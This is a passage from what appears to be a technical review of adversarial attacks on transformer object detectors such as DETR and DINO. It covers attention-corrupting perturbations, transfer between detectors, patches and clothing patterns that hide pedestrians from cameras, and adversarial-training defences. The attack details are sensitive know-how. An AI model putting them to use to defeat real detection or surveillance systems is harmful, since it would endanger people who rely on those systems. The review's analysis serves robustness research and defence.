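| Peak-suppression | Give the lowest-scoring key the highest score and all others the lowest | 0, 0, 3 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.91 |
| Permutation | Shuffle the scores at random | for example 1, 0, 3 | 0.11, 0.04, 0.84 |

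If the attacker reached the dispersion target exactly, attention would give every object token the same average of the whole image. Re-ranking and peak-suppression would make the ear token attend mostly to the road. Permutation keeps the original attention weights but assigns them to unrelated parts of the image.

On rows as long as DETR's with one sharp peak, these targets either flatten the peak or move it to another key. Suppose one key scores 8 points higher than the other 849, which are tied, so that it receives 78 percent of the attention. Re-ranking puts that key last and leaves the other 849 tied for first with about 0.1 percent each, which is almost the same as dispersion. Peak-suppression and permutation both move the 78 percent to a different key.

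The loss also changes when the same number is added to every score in a row, even though this leaves the softmax weights unchanged. A row of (5, 5, 5) already spreads attention evenly, yet its squared error against the dispersion target is 25, compared with 3.3 for the clean row (3, 1, 0). PGD on this loss may therefore change the token features in ways that don't affect the attention weights.

### The same attack on deformable attention

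In DINO's encoder, a token has only 16 scores per head, one for each of its sampling points. Jayasundara and colleagues apply the same four rules to this shorter row and leave the rest of the attack unchanged. Dispersion pushes the weight on every point toward 1/16, and re-ranking gives the least weight to the point that had the most.

Unlike Attention-Fool, the attack doesn't need a key that all queries share, since it corrupts each token's weights separately.

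The loss covers the weights of the sampling points but not their positions. If the points stayed where they were, the token on the dog's ear would still read mostly from places near the ear, but in the wrong proportions. That alone seems unlikely to destroy detection. However, the detector computes the positions from the same features as the weights, so the perturbation probably moves the points as well. Alam and colleagues had already shown with their patches that moving the sampling points can do great damage.

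### Results on DETR and DINO

The next table gives the mAP on COCO's 5,000 validation images.

| Detector | No perturbation | Random noise, same budget | Dispersion | Re-ranking | Peak-suppression | Permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-R50 | 42.1 | 39.9 | 0.97 | 1.28 | 2.48 | 2.58 |
| DINO-Swin-L | 56.8 | 56.2 | 4.73 | 1.44 | 1.59 | 9.22 |

The best target for each detector removed more than 97 percent of its score, while random noise did little harm. On DETR-R50, where plain AFOG left 4.1 mAP, all four targets did better than AFOG. On DINO-Swin-L, where AFOG left 7.3 mAP, only permutation did worse than AFOG.

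Jayasundara and colleagues describe the result on DETR-R50 as a roughly fourfold reduction in remaining mAP compared with AFOG. The difference in points is small, because AFOG removes 38.0 of the 42.1 points and the new attack removes 3.1 more. The results at weaker settings are more informative, because even with a quarter of the budget (2 levels) or half the steps, the new attack left DETR-R50 with a lower score than AFOG did at full strength.

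On DETR-R50, dispersion and re-ranking, which flatten a sharp attention peak, reduced the detector to about 1 mAP, while peak-suppression and permutation, which move the peak, reduced it to about 2.5. The two pairs also differ in how they treat a constant shared by all attention scores in a row. Dispersion and re-ranking set the same target for (103, 101, 100) as for (3, 1, 0), so the attacker must remove the extra 100, whereas the other two rules keep it. Either difference could explain the gap in mAP, but neither explains why dispersion was much weaker than re-ranking on DINO-Swin-L.

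### Which layer, and which side of the softmax

On DETR-R50, Jayasundara and colleagues also ran the dispersion attack on each encoder layer separately and on all six together:

| Layer attacked | Remaining mAP |
|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 3.60 |
| Layer 2 | 4.61 |
| Layer 3 | 7.36 |
| Layer 4 | 3.36 |
| Layer 5 | 2.57 |
| Layer 6 | 0.97 |
| All six | 1.03 |

They attribute the last layer's result to its position, because its output goes directly to the decoder. This explanation fits the steady improvement from layer 3 to layer 6, but not why layer 1 is a better target than layers 2 and 3. Attacking all six layers brings no further gain. The advantage over AFOG also depends on the layer, since the attacks on layers 2 and 3 are weaker than AFOG.

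Whether the loss is applied before or after the softmax matters even more. Dispersion left 7.96 mAP with a loss on the attention weights, after the softmax, compared with 0.97 with a loss on the logits. Jayasundara and colleagues attribute this to the weak gradients that Lovisotto and colleagues had found for losses applied after the softmax. That is plausible, but adding the same constant to all scores can change a loss on the logits without changing one on the weights. Some of the logit loss's extra strength may therefore come from changes to the features that don't affect attention.

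An attacker could test the two explanations by subtracting each row's mean from both the scores and their targets before computing the loss. This would remove the shared constant without bringing back the softmax's weak gradients. If dispersion still left the detector with about 1 mAP, the gradients would be the likely explanation.

### Comparison with AFOG-V

Jayasundara and colleagues compare their attack with plain AFOG on eight detectors, using dispersion throughout. They report a lower score than AFOG on seven of them, with ConvNeXt as the narrow exception. Their tables leave out AFOG-V, the version that makes objects vanish, although Yahn and colleagues had listed its scores beside those of plain AFOG. Adding it changes the picture:

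| Detector | Attention in the encoder | Clean | AFOG | AFOG-V | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-R50 | dense | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 0.97 |
| DETR-R101 | dense | 43.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 0.93 |
| DINO-R50 | deformable | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 4.18 |
| DINO-ConvNeXt | deformable | 55.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.98 |
| DINO-Swin-L | deformable | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 4.73 |
| DINO-InternImage | deformable | 56.9 | 7.3 | 2.8 | 5.75 |
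| DINO-FocalNet | deformable | 58.5 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 4.12 |
| DINO-EVA | deformable | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 11.56 |

Dispersion is clearly the strongest attack on the two DETR models. AFOG-V is stronger on all six DINO models, where it typically reduces the detector's score to about half of what dispersion leaves. The gap is widest on EVA, where dispersion is barely stronger than plain AFOG.

Re-ranking and peak-suppression both beat AFOG-V on DINO-Swin-L, leaving 1.44 and 1.59 mAP against AFOG-V's 2.4, so the claim to the strongest result on that detector holds. For the other five DINO models, Jayasundara and colleagues report only dispersion. On Swin-L, dispersion left 3.3 times as much mAP as re-ranking. The same ratio would put re-ranking ahead of AFOG-V on the other five models, but nobody has shown that it applies to them.

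Jayasundara and colleagues tested on COCO's validation images, while Yahn and colleagues write that they used "test-dev" and give its size as 5,000 images. Yahn and colleagues probably meant the validation set, since Voxel51's *coco 2017* lists 5,000 images for that set and 40,670 for the test set. According to COCO (2017), only the training and validation annotations are public, and researchers have to upload test-dev results to a server for scoring.

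The clean scores also suggest that Yahn and colleagues used the validation set. Most of their detectors came from the detrex software library, whose *Model Zoo* lists validation scores of 42.0 for DETR-R50, 49.2 for DINO-R50, 56.9 for DINO-Swin-L and 58.5 for DINO-FocalNet, all within 0.1 of Yahn and colleagues' figures. The two papers' clean scores are identical for all eight detectors, so a difference in test images is unlikely to explain the differences between the attacks.

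### Whether attention itself is the weak point

Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the attention structure, because detection collapses whichever way they corrupt the attention. They leave the reasons to future work. But their results also fit another explanation, that the attack may succeed mainly by ruining the features the backbone passes to the encoder.

The attacker can't change attention directly. The perturbation changes the pixels, the backbone turns them into different features, and the encoder computes its queries, keys and values from those features. In DETR, one head's output at token t is the sum of the value vectors vₛ under the attention weights Aₜₛ. If the perturbation changes the weights by ΔA and the values by Δv, the output changes by

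Σₛ ΔAₜₛ vₛ + Σₛ Aₜₛ Δvₛ + Σₛ ΔAₜₛ Δvₛ.

Only the first sum is an effect of attention alone.

If the three keys in the earlier example have values of 10, 2 and 0, the output with the clean weights is about 8.7. Spreading the attention evenly lowers it to 4.0. Keeping the clean weights but lowering the first value from 10 to about 4.5 also gives 4.0, so later layers would receive the same number either way. Jayasundara and colleagues' diagram of the targets keeps the values fixed, but perturbing the image generally changes them too, along with the token's own previous vector, which each encoder layer adds to the attention output.

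The connection is even closer in DINO, where the score for a sampling point is a linear function of the token's features. To move the scores towards a target, the attack has to move the features in particular directions, so it is also an attack on features.

The success of four different targets could mean that detection depends on intact attention. It could also mean that any loss that forces a large change inside the encoder is enough for the attack to succeed, in which case a corrupted target for the value vectors should work about as well. The random-noise control can't distinguish these explanations, because the noise isn't guided by a gradient and so may not change either the features or the attention very much.

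#### What the Lipschitz theorem contributes

Jayasundara and colleagues also cite a theoretical reason to suspect attention. A function f is Lipschitz if there is a constant C such that

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ C · ‖x − y‖

for all inputs x and y, so that a small change in the input can never cause more than C times as large a change in the output. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that dot-product self-attention has no such constant.

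A three-token example shows why no constant bounds the sensitivity of dot-product attention for all inputs. Suppose each token is a single number, with values 0, t and −t, and the score between two tokens is their product. The token at 0 attends equally to all three, so its output is 0. If it moves slightly towards t, it gives more weight to the token at t and less to the one at −t. Its output initially changes at a rate of 2t²/3 + 1/3, so doubling t makes the layer roughly four times as sensitive when t is large, and t can be any size.

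The theorem allows tokens of unlimited size, but pixel values have a fixed range, which limits the features a given backbone can compute from them. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reviews bounds that hold within a limited region and grow with the number of tokens and the size of the inputs. Attention therefore has a finite Lipschitz constant on real images, though it may be very large. Jayasundara and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem concerns a worst-case rate, not any specific perturbation, and use it only as motivation. It also covers only dot-product attention, so it can't explain the results on DINO's deformable encoder.

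#### Evidence from attacks on features

Other attacks can ruin DETR's detections without an attention objective. OSFD, for example, uses a loss that contains only backbone features. In the benchmark results above, Winter and colleagues found that OSFD images made on other detectors harmed DETR-R50 about as much as they harmed convolutional detectors, although they conclude that current attacks transfer poorly to newer transformer detectors such as DINO. An OSFD attack computed on DETR itself would probably do more harm. The benchmark isn't directly comparable with the tests of the attention attack, because it used a different dataset and a more lenient IoU threshold.

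Attention maps can't settle the question either, because Nazeri and colleagues found that PGD and C&W attacks disturb them even when targeting only class labels.

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives indirect evidence of the backbone's role. Its perturbations transferred between object detection and segmentation models with the same backbone architecture, and the paper concludes that the backbone matters more for transfer. The attacks targeted the models' outputs, so this result doesn't show how the attention attack works.

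Layer 1 of DETR's encoder reads the backbone's features almost directly, after one layer that reduces their dimension and the addition of the positional encoding. Dispersion on layer 1's scores left 3.60 mAP, already below AFOG's 4.1. An attacker can therefore do most of the damage with a loss that involves no deeper part of the encoder. The stronger result on layer 6 could mean that attention matters more there, or that the perturbation has disturbed more of the encoder by the time it changes those scores.

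#### Experiments that would separate attention from features

The most direct experiment would be to run DETR on the clean photograph and overwrite the last layer's attention weights for the object tokens with the dispersion target, leaving all the values intact. If mAP fell to about 1, corrupted attention in that layer would be enough to destroy detection, whereas a fall only to 30 would mean that most of the attack's effect must come from elsewhere. Carion and colleagues' DETR without an encoder still scored 36.7, but they had trained it that way, so its score is weak evidence of how the full model would respond.

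The reverse experiment would use the perturbed photograph and restore the clean attention weights in every encoder layer. A large recovery in accuracy would show that the damage depends on the changed weights. Lovisotto and colleagues ran a similar test on their patch. They restored the one token it had captured and recovered most of the lost accuracy. A whole-image perturbation affects every token, so the researcher would have to restore the attention weights instead.

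A third experiment would compare the attack with one aimed only at features. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) describes a suitable "backbone attack", which uses PGD to maximize the difference between the backbone's features for the clean and perturbed images, with a measure based on cosine similarity. It requires no knowledge of the layers after the backbone. If this attack also left DETR-R50 with about 1 mAP at 8 levels and ten steps, targeting attention would offer no clear advantage. If it reduced mAP less, the result would be harder to interpret, because a large change in the features may not be the one that harms detection most.

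Replacing the backbone could also test whether the encoder's vulnerability depends largely on the features it receives. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, found that pre-training the backbone on adversarial images was essential for making detectors more robust, even with the detectors' structure unchanged. If the attention attack did much less damage to a DETR with such a backbone and an ordinarily trained encoder, that would show that the features are largely responsible.

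## How attacks made on transformer detectors transfer to other detectors

Transfer tests give some evidence about how an attack works, as well as about the danger it poses to detectors whose parameters the attacker doesn't know. For example, Faster R-CNN has no transformer encoder, so if a perturbation made on DETR also ruins Faster R-CNN's detections, corrupted encoder attention can't explain that failure.

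### From DETR to Faster R-CNN

Nazeri and colleagues measured transfer by dividing the victim's drop in mAP by that of the surrogate, the detector used to compute the attack. On COCO, their PGD attack with the smaller step size lowered DETR-R50 from 42.0 to 9.5 mAP, a drop of 32.5 points. The same images had a transfer rate of 106.2 percent on DETR-R101, which therefore lost about 34.5 points and ended near 9.0 mAP. PGD computed on DETR-R101 itself lowered it to 8.6 mAP, so an attacker who has only DETR-R50 can do almost as much damage to DETR-R101 as one with full access to it.

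The rates on the two DC5 versions were 109.0 and 109.3 percent. A rate can exceed 100 percent because these detectors score higher before the attack, so their scores can fall further.

On a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, the rate was 54.8 percent, which Nazeri and colleagues call limited transfer. But the rate doesn't account for the detector's clean score, which they don't give for COCO. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) lists 36.88 mAP for a Faster R-CNN with the same backbone. If theirs scored about the same, the 17.8 points it lost on the PGD images were 48 percent of its clean score. If they used a stronger version with 42.0 mAP, the loss was still 42 percent.

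The next table converts the rates for images made on DETR-R50 into losses on Faster R-CNN. The COCO percentages are based on an assumed clean score of 36.88, and the KITTI percentages on the clean score of 55.3 that Nazeri and colleagues report.

| Attack on DETR-R50 | COCO rate | COCO points lost | COCO relative loss | KITTI rate | KITTI points lost | KITTI relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
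| FGSM, about 13 levels | 66.9% | 8.5 | 23% | 84.1% | 18.2 | 33% |
| PGD, 10 levels | 54.8% | 17.8 | 48% | 77.6% | 25.9 | 47% |
| C&W, c = 3 | 66.7% | 21.0 | 57% | 72.2% | 23.5 | 43% |
| DETR-specific attack | 43.5% | 14.6 | 40% | – | – | – |

Across the four DETR surrogates, the rates on Faster R-CNN ranged from 72 to 106 percent on KITTI, much higher than on COCO. Under PGD, most of the difference comes from Faster R-CNN's higher clean score on KITTI rather than stronger transfer, since the detector lost nearly the same share of its clean score on both datasets. Nazeri and colleagues suggest that the higher rates may reflect a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but the PGD results show no sign of one.

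The rate is also biased towards weak attacks. Nazeri and colleagues conclude that FGSM transfers best to Faster R-CNN, and argue that it could be useful when the attacker can't access the victim. But FGSM did the least damage of the four attacks on COCO, less than half as much as PGD, and its rate is high because it also did little damage to the surrogate.

The DETR-specific attack adds box losses from the intermediate decoder layers to C&W. It lowered DETR-R50's score by 2 points more than C&W did, but lowered Faster R-CNN's by 6 points less. This fits Nazeri and colleagues' explanation that the attack's losses are specific to DETR. The two attacks differ in other ways too, so the decoder losses may not be the only cause.

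PGD images lose almost none of their strength when transferred among versions of DETR, so transfer to Faster R-CNN can fairly be called "limited" by comparison. But Faster R-CNN still loses about half its score, so the word is misleading if it suggests that the detector is safe. Such a loss would also make it a poor backup if different detectors were combined as a defence, as Nazeri and colleagues propose.

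### Other surrogates and victims

These tests did not include a convolutional surrogate. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* uses several convolutional surrogates, along with Mask2Former, a segmentation model with object queries and a transformer decoder like DETR's. It ran 40 steps of PGD with a budget of 16 levels on 1,000 driving images. The next table shows the mAP remaining after the attack, with an asterisk where the surrogate and victim were the same model.

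| Victim | Clean | Images from Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Images from Faster R-CNN, Swin-T | Images from Mask2Former, Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 30.2 | 0.18* | 18.4 | 24.7 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 28.7 | 2.2 | 17.0 | 23.1 |
| Faster R-CNN, Swin-T | 31.8 | 17.0 | 1.5* | 22.4 |
| Mask2Former, Swin-T | 21.0 | 9.4 | 7.1 | 2.8* |

Attacks transferred almost completely between the two convolutional detectors with ResNet-50. RetinaNet lost 92 percent of its score on images perturbed using Faster R-CNN. In Nazeri and colleagues' tests, Faster R-CNN lost far less on images perturbed using DETR, although the larger perturbation budget and extra steps in the RetinaNet test account for some of the difference.

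The Mask2Former results complicate the paper's conclusion that the backbone matters most. Faster R-CNN with Swin-T lost 30 percent on images made by attacking Mask2Former, which has the same type of backbone, and 47 percent on images made by attacking a Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50. The Mask2Former images were also less effective against the ResNet-50 detectors than those made on Faster R-CNN with Swin-T. A shared backbone type was not enough for strong transfer, and something about Mask2Former's later layers, its training or the loss that the attacker maximised seems to have made the perturbations more specific to that model.

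A visible pattern can transfer much better when it is made on a transformer detector. In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained clothing patterns that hide pedestrians from cameras mounted high above the street. Patterns made on Deformable DETR had a success rate of about 74 percent on YOLO detectors. Patterns made on YOLO detectors reached 16 to 62 percent on Deformable DETR and only 4 to 30 percent on Faster R-CNN, even though Faster R-CNN is convolutional like YOLO.

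In another test by Huang and colleagues, a plain white pattern reached only 17 percent on YOLOv2, so covering the clothes explains little of the 74 percent. The Deformable DETR surrogate used a ResNet-50 and the YOLO detectors used other convolutional backbones, so the pattern also transferred across backbones. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two directions of transfer to detection heads and training objectives, but they didn't test these separately. Their attack suppresses person detections and doesn't target attention.

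### Attention corruption between DETR and DINO

Jayasundara and colleagues tested whether their attack on the encoder's attention transfers between DETR-R50, which has dense attention, and DINO-R50, which has deformable attention. They compared the attack using the dispersion target, which spreads attention evenly, with plain AFOG. The last two columns below are calculated from their scores and the clean scores of 42.1 for DETR-R50 and 49.2 for DINO-R50.

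| Surrogate → victim | Attack | mAP left on surrogate | mAP left on victim | Victim's relative loss | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-R50 → DINO-R50 | AFOG | 4.1 | 17.81 | 64% | 83% |
| DETR-R50 → DINO-R50 | Attention corruption | 0.97 | 12.19 | 75% | 90% |
| DINO-R50 → DETR-R50 | AFOG | 5.3 | 13.20 | 69% | 66% |
| DINO-R50 → DETR-R50 | Attention corruption | 4.18 | 12.35 | 71% | 66% |

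When the attacks were transferred from DETR to DINO, targeting attention left DINO's score 5.6 points lower than AFOG did. The advantage on DETR itself was only 3.1 points, so the improvement doesn't come only from a stronger attack on the surrogate. From DINO to DETR, the advantage was less than one point and the transfer rates were nearly equal. Jayasundara and colleagues report a single score for each attack and direction, so a difference that small could be chance.

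AFOG is also a weak baseline for transfer tests. Winter and colleagues left it out of their benchmark because its perturbations were too fragile under resizing. OSFD, which distorts backbone features and transfers well between detectors, would be a stronger baseline.

Both detectors have a ResNet-50 backbone, so the test shows transfer across types of attention but not across backbones. The shared backbone may be the main reason for the transfer, because if the two ResNets respond similarly to the perturbation, DINO's encoder receives damaged features whatever kind of attention it uses.

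### Localized Query Attack on five transformer detectors

*Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors* has the broadest test of whether an attention attack transfers. The researchers trained patches on DETR with INRIA Person images and tested them against five other transformer detectors. They placed the patches on people in INRIA Person's test images and in COCO Person, the 1,695 COCO validation images that contain at least one person. COCO Person is the harder test because its images weren't used to train the patches.

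For comparison, five other patches were trained on DETR in the same way. AdvPatch, the baseline, only raises the background score. T-SEA adds random changes to the image, the patch and the surrogate model so that the patch depends less on one model. Patch-Fool draws the model's attention from across the image to the patch. PNA ("Pay No Attention") ignores the part of the gradient that passes through the attention weights. GNS rescales gradients that might tie the patch too closely to DETR.

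The next table gives the average drop in mAP for the "person" class over the five victims, at an IoU threshold of 0.50.

| Patch made on DETR | Drop on INRIA Person | Drop on COCO Person |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 30.11 | 23.48 |
| Patch-Fool | 35.76 | 27.02 |
| T-SEA | 37.27 | 26.75 |
| PNA | 38.10 | 28.66 |
| GNS | 39.29 | 28.85 |
| Localized Query Attack | 57.67 | 39.22 |

On INRIA Person, the new attack beat GNS, the next best, by 18.4 points. On COCO Person, the paper prints an average of 33.82 for it, which would make the margin 5.0 points, but the five scores in the same row average 39.22, which would make the margin 10.4. Either the printed average or one of the scores must be wrong.

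Among the rival attacks, PNA, which disregards attention, transferred slightly better than Patch-Fool, which targets it. Including attention in the loss therefore doesn't help an attacker much by itself. The choice of tokens and the balance with the other losses seem to matter more. With equal weights on its losses, the new attack did slightly worse than GNS on INRIA Person.

The five victims also differed widely:

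| Victim | Backbone | INRIA Person, clean | Drop from AdvPatch | Drop with encoder loss added | Drop from full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor-DETR | ResNet-50 | 80.87 | 32.74 | 56.44 | 64.38 |
| DAB-DETR | ResNet-50 | 79.81 | 26.35 | 61.20 | 60.37 |
| Conditional-DETR | ResNet-50 | 75.04 | 38.29 | 55.52 | 68.53 |
| Deformable DETR | ResNet-50 | 81.19 | 36.48 | 49.28 | 56.62 |
| DINO | Swin | 84.98 | 16.68 | 33.55 | 38.45 |

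The full attack removed 70 to 91 percent of the clean score on the four detectors with ResNet-50, the same backbone family as DETR's, and 45 percent on DINO with Swin. On COCO Person, it removed 58 to 75 percent on the ResNet-50 detectors and 47 percent on DINO. DINO may have lost the least because it was the only target with another type of backbone, but its training and decoder also differ. Deformable attention alone can't explain the smaller loss, because Deformable DETR lost far more.

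The encoder loss still helped on both detectors with deformable attention, adding 13 and 17 points to the baseline's drop. A patch can't capture a key shared by all tokens in those encoders, so the loss must improve the patch in some other way. Training a patch to attract attention in DETR may also make it produce strong backbone features that disturb other detectors.

The researchers also displayed the patch on a tablet and filmed the scene with a smartphone. They ran Anchor-DETR and Deformable DETR on the video and counted detections with a confidence above 0.7. They show frames from a clip of about 12 seconds. The trial suggests that the patch can work through a camera, but they report no success rate and no comparison with a blank tablet or an ordinary picture. Lighting, viewing angle and the choice of display all affected the results.

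### Whether targeting attention helps transfer

Targeting attention seems to help attacks transfer between transformer detectors, but how much is uncertain. The encoder loss in Localized Query Attack added about 22 points on average, while the small perturbations of Jayasundara and colleagues gained 5.6 points in one direction and almost nothing in the other. Neither test shows that attacking attention makes transfer worse. The DETR-specific attack transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, but its extra losses concern the decoder's boxes, not attention.

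The evidence doesn't extend to convolutional victim models. Neither the experiments by Jayasundara and colleagues nor the tests of Localized Query Attack included any. Yahn and colleagues ran AFOG directly on convolutional detectors, with a separate perturbation for each, so their results don't measure transfer. The 2026 experiments with Mask2Former and Deformable DETR include convolutional victims, but those attacks target the models' outputs.

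Transfer to transformer detectors with other backbones has been studied almost as little. DINO with Swin is the only such detector attacked with an attention patch, and there is no corresponding result for small attention perturbations. Yahn and colleagues list a related result for GALD, an attack that makes perturbations on vision transformer classifiers. With a budget of 16 levels, it left DETR-R50, which has a convolutional backbone, at 20.6 mAP. Given that budget and the use of classifiers as surrogates, the result is weak evidence of how a perturbation made on DETR would affect DINO-Swin-L.

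The most useful missing test, and one of the simplest, is to run Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 on the attention-corruption images made on DETR-R50 and on ordinary PGD images with the same budget. If both sets removed about half of Faster R-CNN's score, the attention attack would be doing much of its damage through backbone features. If the attention-corruption images barely lowered Faster R-CNN's score but still disabled DINO-R50, that would be good evidence that the attack exploits something specific to transformer detectors.

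## Adversarial training and robust backbones

Adversarial training tries to make a detector less sensitive to perturbations by training it on perturbed images. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where f_θ is the model with parameters θ and E is the average over the training images. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the model learns from the attacked images.

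Perturbations have to be recomputed throughout training, because one that fooled an earlier version of the model may not fool the current one. With ten PGD steps per update, training takes about ten times as long as usual. Free adversarial training reduces this time by using a single backward pass to compute the gradients for both the image and the parameters, then updating both at once. It repeats each batch of images several times in a row so that the perturbation can develop, and makes proportionally fewer passes through the dataset. The total training time is then close to that of ordinary training.

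### Two losses that can conflict

*Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) extended adversarial training from classifiers to detectors. Using SSD, it found that attacking either the class loss or the box loss harms both labels and boxes, since both depend on the same backbone. But the gradients of the two losses often have opposite signs at individual pixels. For example, if a pixel's red value has a gradient of +3 for the class loss and −2 for the box loss, the sum is +1, so an attack step on the combined loss raises the red value, which reduces the box loss.

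At each training step, MTD (for "multi-task domain") makes two perturbed copies of the image, one with an FGSM step on the class loss and one with an FGSM step on the box loss. It then trains on the copy with the higher total loss. This avoids adding the gradients of the two losses when computing the perturbation.

The next table gives the mAP of SSD on PASCAL VOC, with a budget of 8 levels and an IoU threshold of 0.50.

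| Loss attacked during training | Clean | Class-loss attack | Box-loss attack | DAG | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| Class only | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 43.4 |
| Box only | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 43.6 |
| Sum of both | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 40.8 |
| Class or box, whichever raises the total loss more (MTD) | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 44.9 |

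MTD beat training on the summed loss in every column, but it cost a third of the clean score.

### Earlier defences under a stronger attack

Two later methods built on this work. Class-wise adversarial training (CWAT) weights the losses so that a class with many objects in an image doesn't dominate the attack. RobustDet adds a discriminator that classifies images as clean or attacked, and the detector uses different convolution weights for each type.

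In their study of backbones, Li and colleagues retested all three methods on PASCAL VOC. Earlier evaluations had used PGD with a step as large as the whole budget. Li and colleagues kept the budget at 8 levels but took 20 steps of 2 levels each, and computed the attack on the defended detector.

RobustDet's developers reported 41.5 mAP under an attack on the class loss, but a newer attack reduced its score to 0.7, below the 1.3 of an undefended SSD. RobustDet's discriminator recognised only large perturbations, so an attack could evade it with a series of small steps. In August 2026, *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* still repeated the original result that RobustDet scores higher than MTD and CWAT on both clean and attacked images.

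MTD and CWAT protected detectors, but no more than adversarial training on the plain, summed detection loss. On SSD under the class-loss attack, MTD kept 19.6 mAP, CWAT 21.0 and adversarial training on the plain loss 20.7, so MTD had lost its earlier advantage over the plain loss. Zhang and Wang trained their detectors from scratch, while Li and colleagues started from detectors already trained on clean images, so the conflict between the losses may matter more in some setups than in others.

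### Starting from a robust backbone

All of these methods started from ordinary weights and used adversarial training only on the detection dataset. Li and colleagues argue that this is too late, because adversarial training needs a lot of data and detection datasets are usually small. Their recipe has two stages:

1. Take a backbone that has already gone through adversarial training as a classifier on ImageNet. Several are publicly available. Producing one costs three to four times as much as ordinary pre-training.
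2. Train the whole detector with free adversarial training, using the AdamW optimiser and a learning rate for the backbone that is one tenth of the usual one.

An ablation on Faster R-CNN shows that the low learning rate is essential with AdamW. The scores are mAP on PASCAL VOC at a threshold of 0.50.

| Backbone trained beforehand on | Backbone learning rate | Clean | Class-loss attack |
|---|---|---|---|
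| Clean images | Full | 54.2 | 20.0 |
| Attacked images | Full | 54.2 | 21.2 |
| Attacked images | One tenth | 69.7 | 32.2 |
| Attacked images | Zero (frozen) | 64.5 | 30.0 |

Training at the full rate erased nearly all of the benefit of the robust backbone. With the backbone frozen, the detector still reached 30.0 mAP under attack, so most of its robustness came from weights that had never been trained on detection. Training an ordinary backbone for ten times as long did not close the gap.

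Li and colleagues suggest that a perturbation grows as it passes through the layers and is best suppressed early. They tested the idea on a ResNet-50 classifier with 100 ImageNet classes. Adversarially training only the first half of the network gave 38.6 percent accuracy under PGD, compared with 9.9 percent when they trained only the second half this way.

### Results for a DETR-type detector

Li and colleagues also applied the recipe to DN-DETR, a transformer detector with dense attention that learns faster than the original DETR. They compared it with two convolutional detectors on COCO, all with ResNet-50 backbones. The perturbation budget was 4 levels, half the usual size. The table again gives mAP at a threshold of 0.50.

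| Detector | Training | Clean | Class-loss attack | Box-loss attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Standard | 62.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | Adversarial, ordinary backbone | 41.2 | 18.6 | 33.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | Adversarial, robust backbone | 49.3 | 25.5 | 40.5 |
| FCOS | Standard | 60.9 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| FCOS | Adversarial, ordinary backbone | 35.6 | 17.7 | 33.9 |
| FCOS | Adversarial, robust backbone | 46.6 | 25.2 | 44.4 |
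| DN-DETR | Standard | 61.9 | 0.2 | 6.4 |
| DN-DETR | Adversarial, ordinary backbone | 44.8 | 18.4 | 43.6 |
| DN-DETR | Adversarial, robust backbone | 49.1 | 27.7 | 43.8 |

Adversarial training works on at least one transformer detector. The robust backbone raised DN-DETR's score under the class-loss attack by 9.3 points compared with the usual recipe, although it made almost no difference under the box-loss attack. However, DN-DETR lost 12.8 points on clean images, and the attack still removed 44 percent of the remaining score. Averaged over all ten IoU thresholds, its mAP on clean images fell from 41.4 to 31.8. Under attack, it was 16.8 overall and 5.3 on small objects.

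The three detectors scored within 2.5 points of one another under the class-loss attack, despite their different designs. Changing the backbone had a larger effect, and all three scored about 32 with a robust ConvNeXt-T. Much of that gain on DN-DETR came from the quality of the pre-training, since the same ConvNeXt-T with weaker adversarial pre-training reached only 28.9.

Li and colleagues then moved computation from the later layers to the backbone. They halved DN-DETR's encoder from six layers to three and added three blocks to its ConvNeXt-T. The detector's score rose slightly, from 52.0 to 53.0 on clean images and from 32.0 to 32.8 under the class-loss attack. The result shows that half of the encoder was dispensable, but not that a shorter encoder is more robust, because they made both changes together.

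These scores probably overstate robustness somewhat. Li and colleagues computed every attack on the defended detector, but used only PGD on variants of the detection loss. DETA looked robust to AFOG until Yahn and colleagues changed the attack's loss, and a different loss could lower DN-DETR's scores too.

### Training against patches and clothing

The same research group later extended the recipe to visible attacks. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains on images that contain both strong local changes and weak global ones. It places a patch at a random position inside about half of the objects' boxes, divides each patch into 64 squares and keeps the 32 with the largest gradients. It also perturbs the whole image by up to 4 levels. As before, training starts from a robust backbone.

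The detectors were tested on how well they detect people under three attacks. AdvPatch is a printable patch, AdvTexture is a repeating clothing pattern, and AdvCaT is a pattern that resembles camouflage. The middle column shows scores for the earlier recipe, which uses only small perturbations across the whole image. All scores are average precision for people at a threshold of 0.50.

| Attack | Detector | Standard training | Small perturbations only | PBCAT |
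|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | Faster R-CNN | 37.3 | 56.1 | 77.6 |
| AdvPatch | FCOS | 53.9 | 29.9 | 58.0 |
| AdvPatch | DN-DETR | 2.4 | 23.5 | 56.3 |
| AdvTexture | Faster R-CNN | 0.2 | 30.5 | 60.2 |
| AdvTexture | FCOS | 0.0 | 30.1 | 55.1 |
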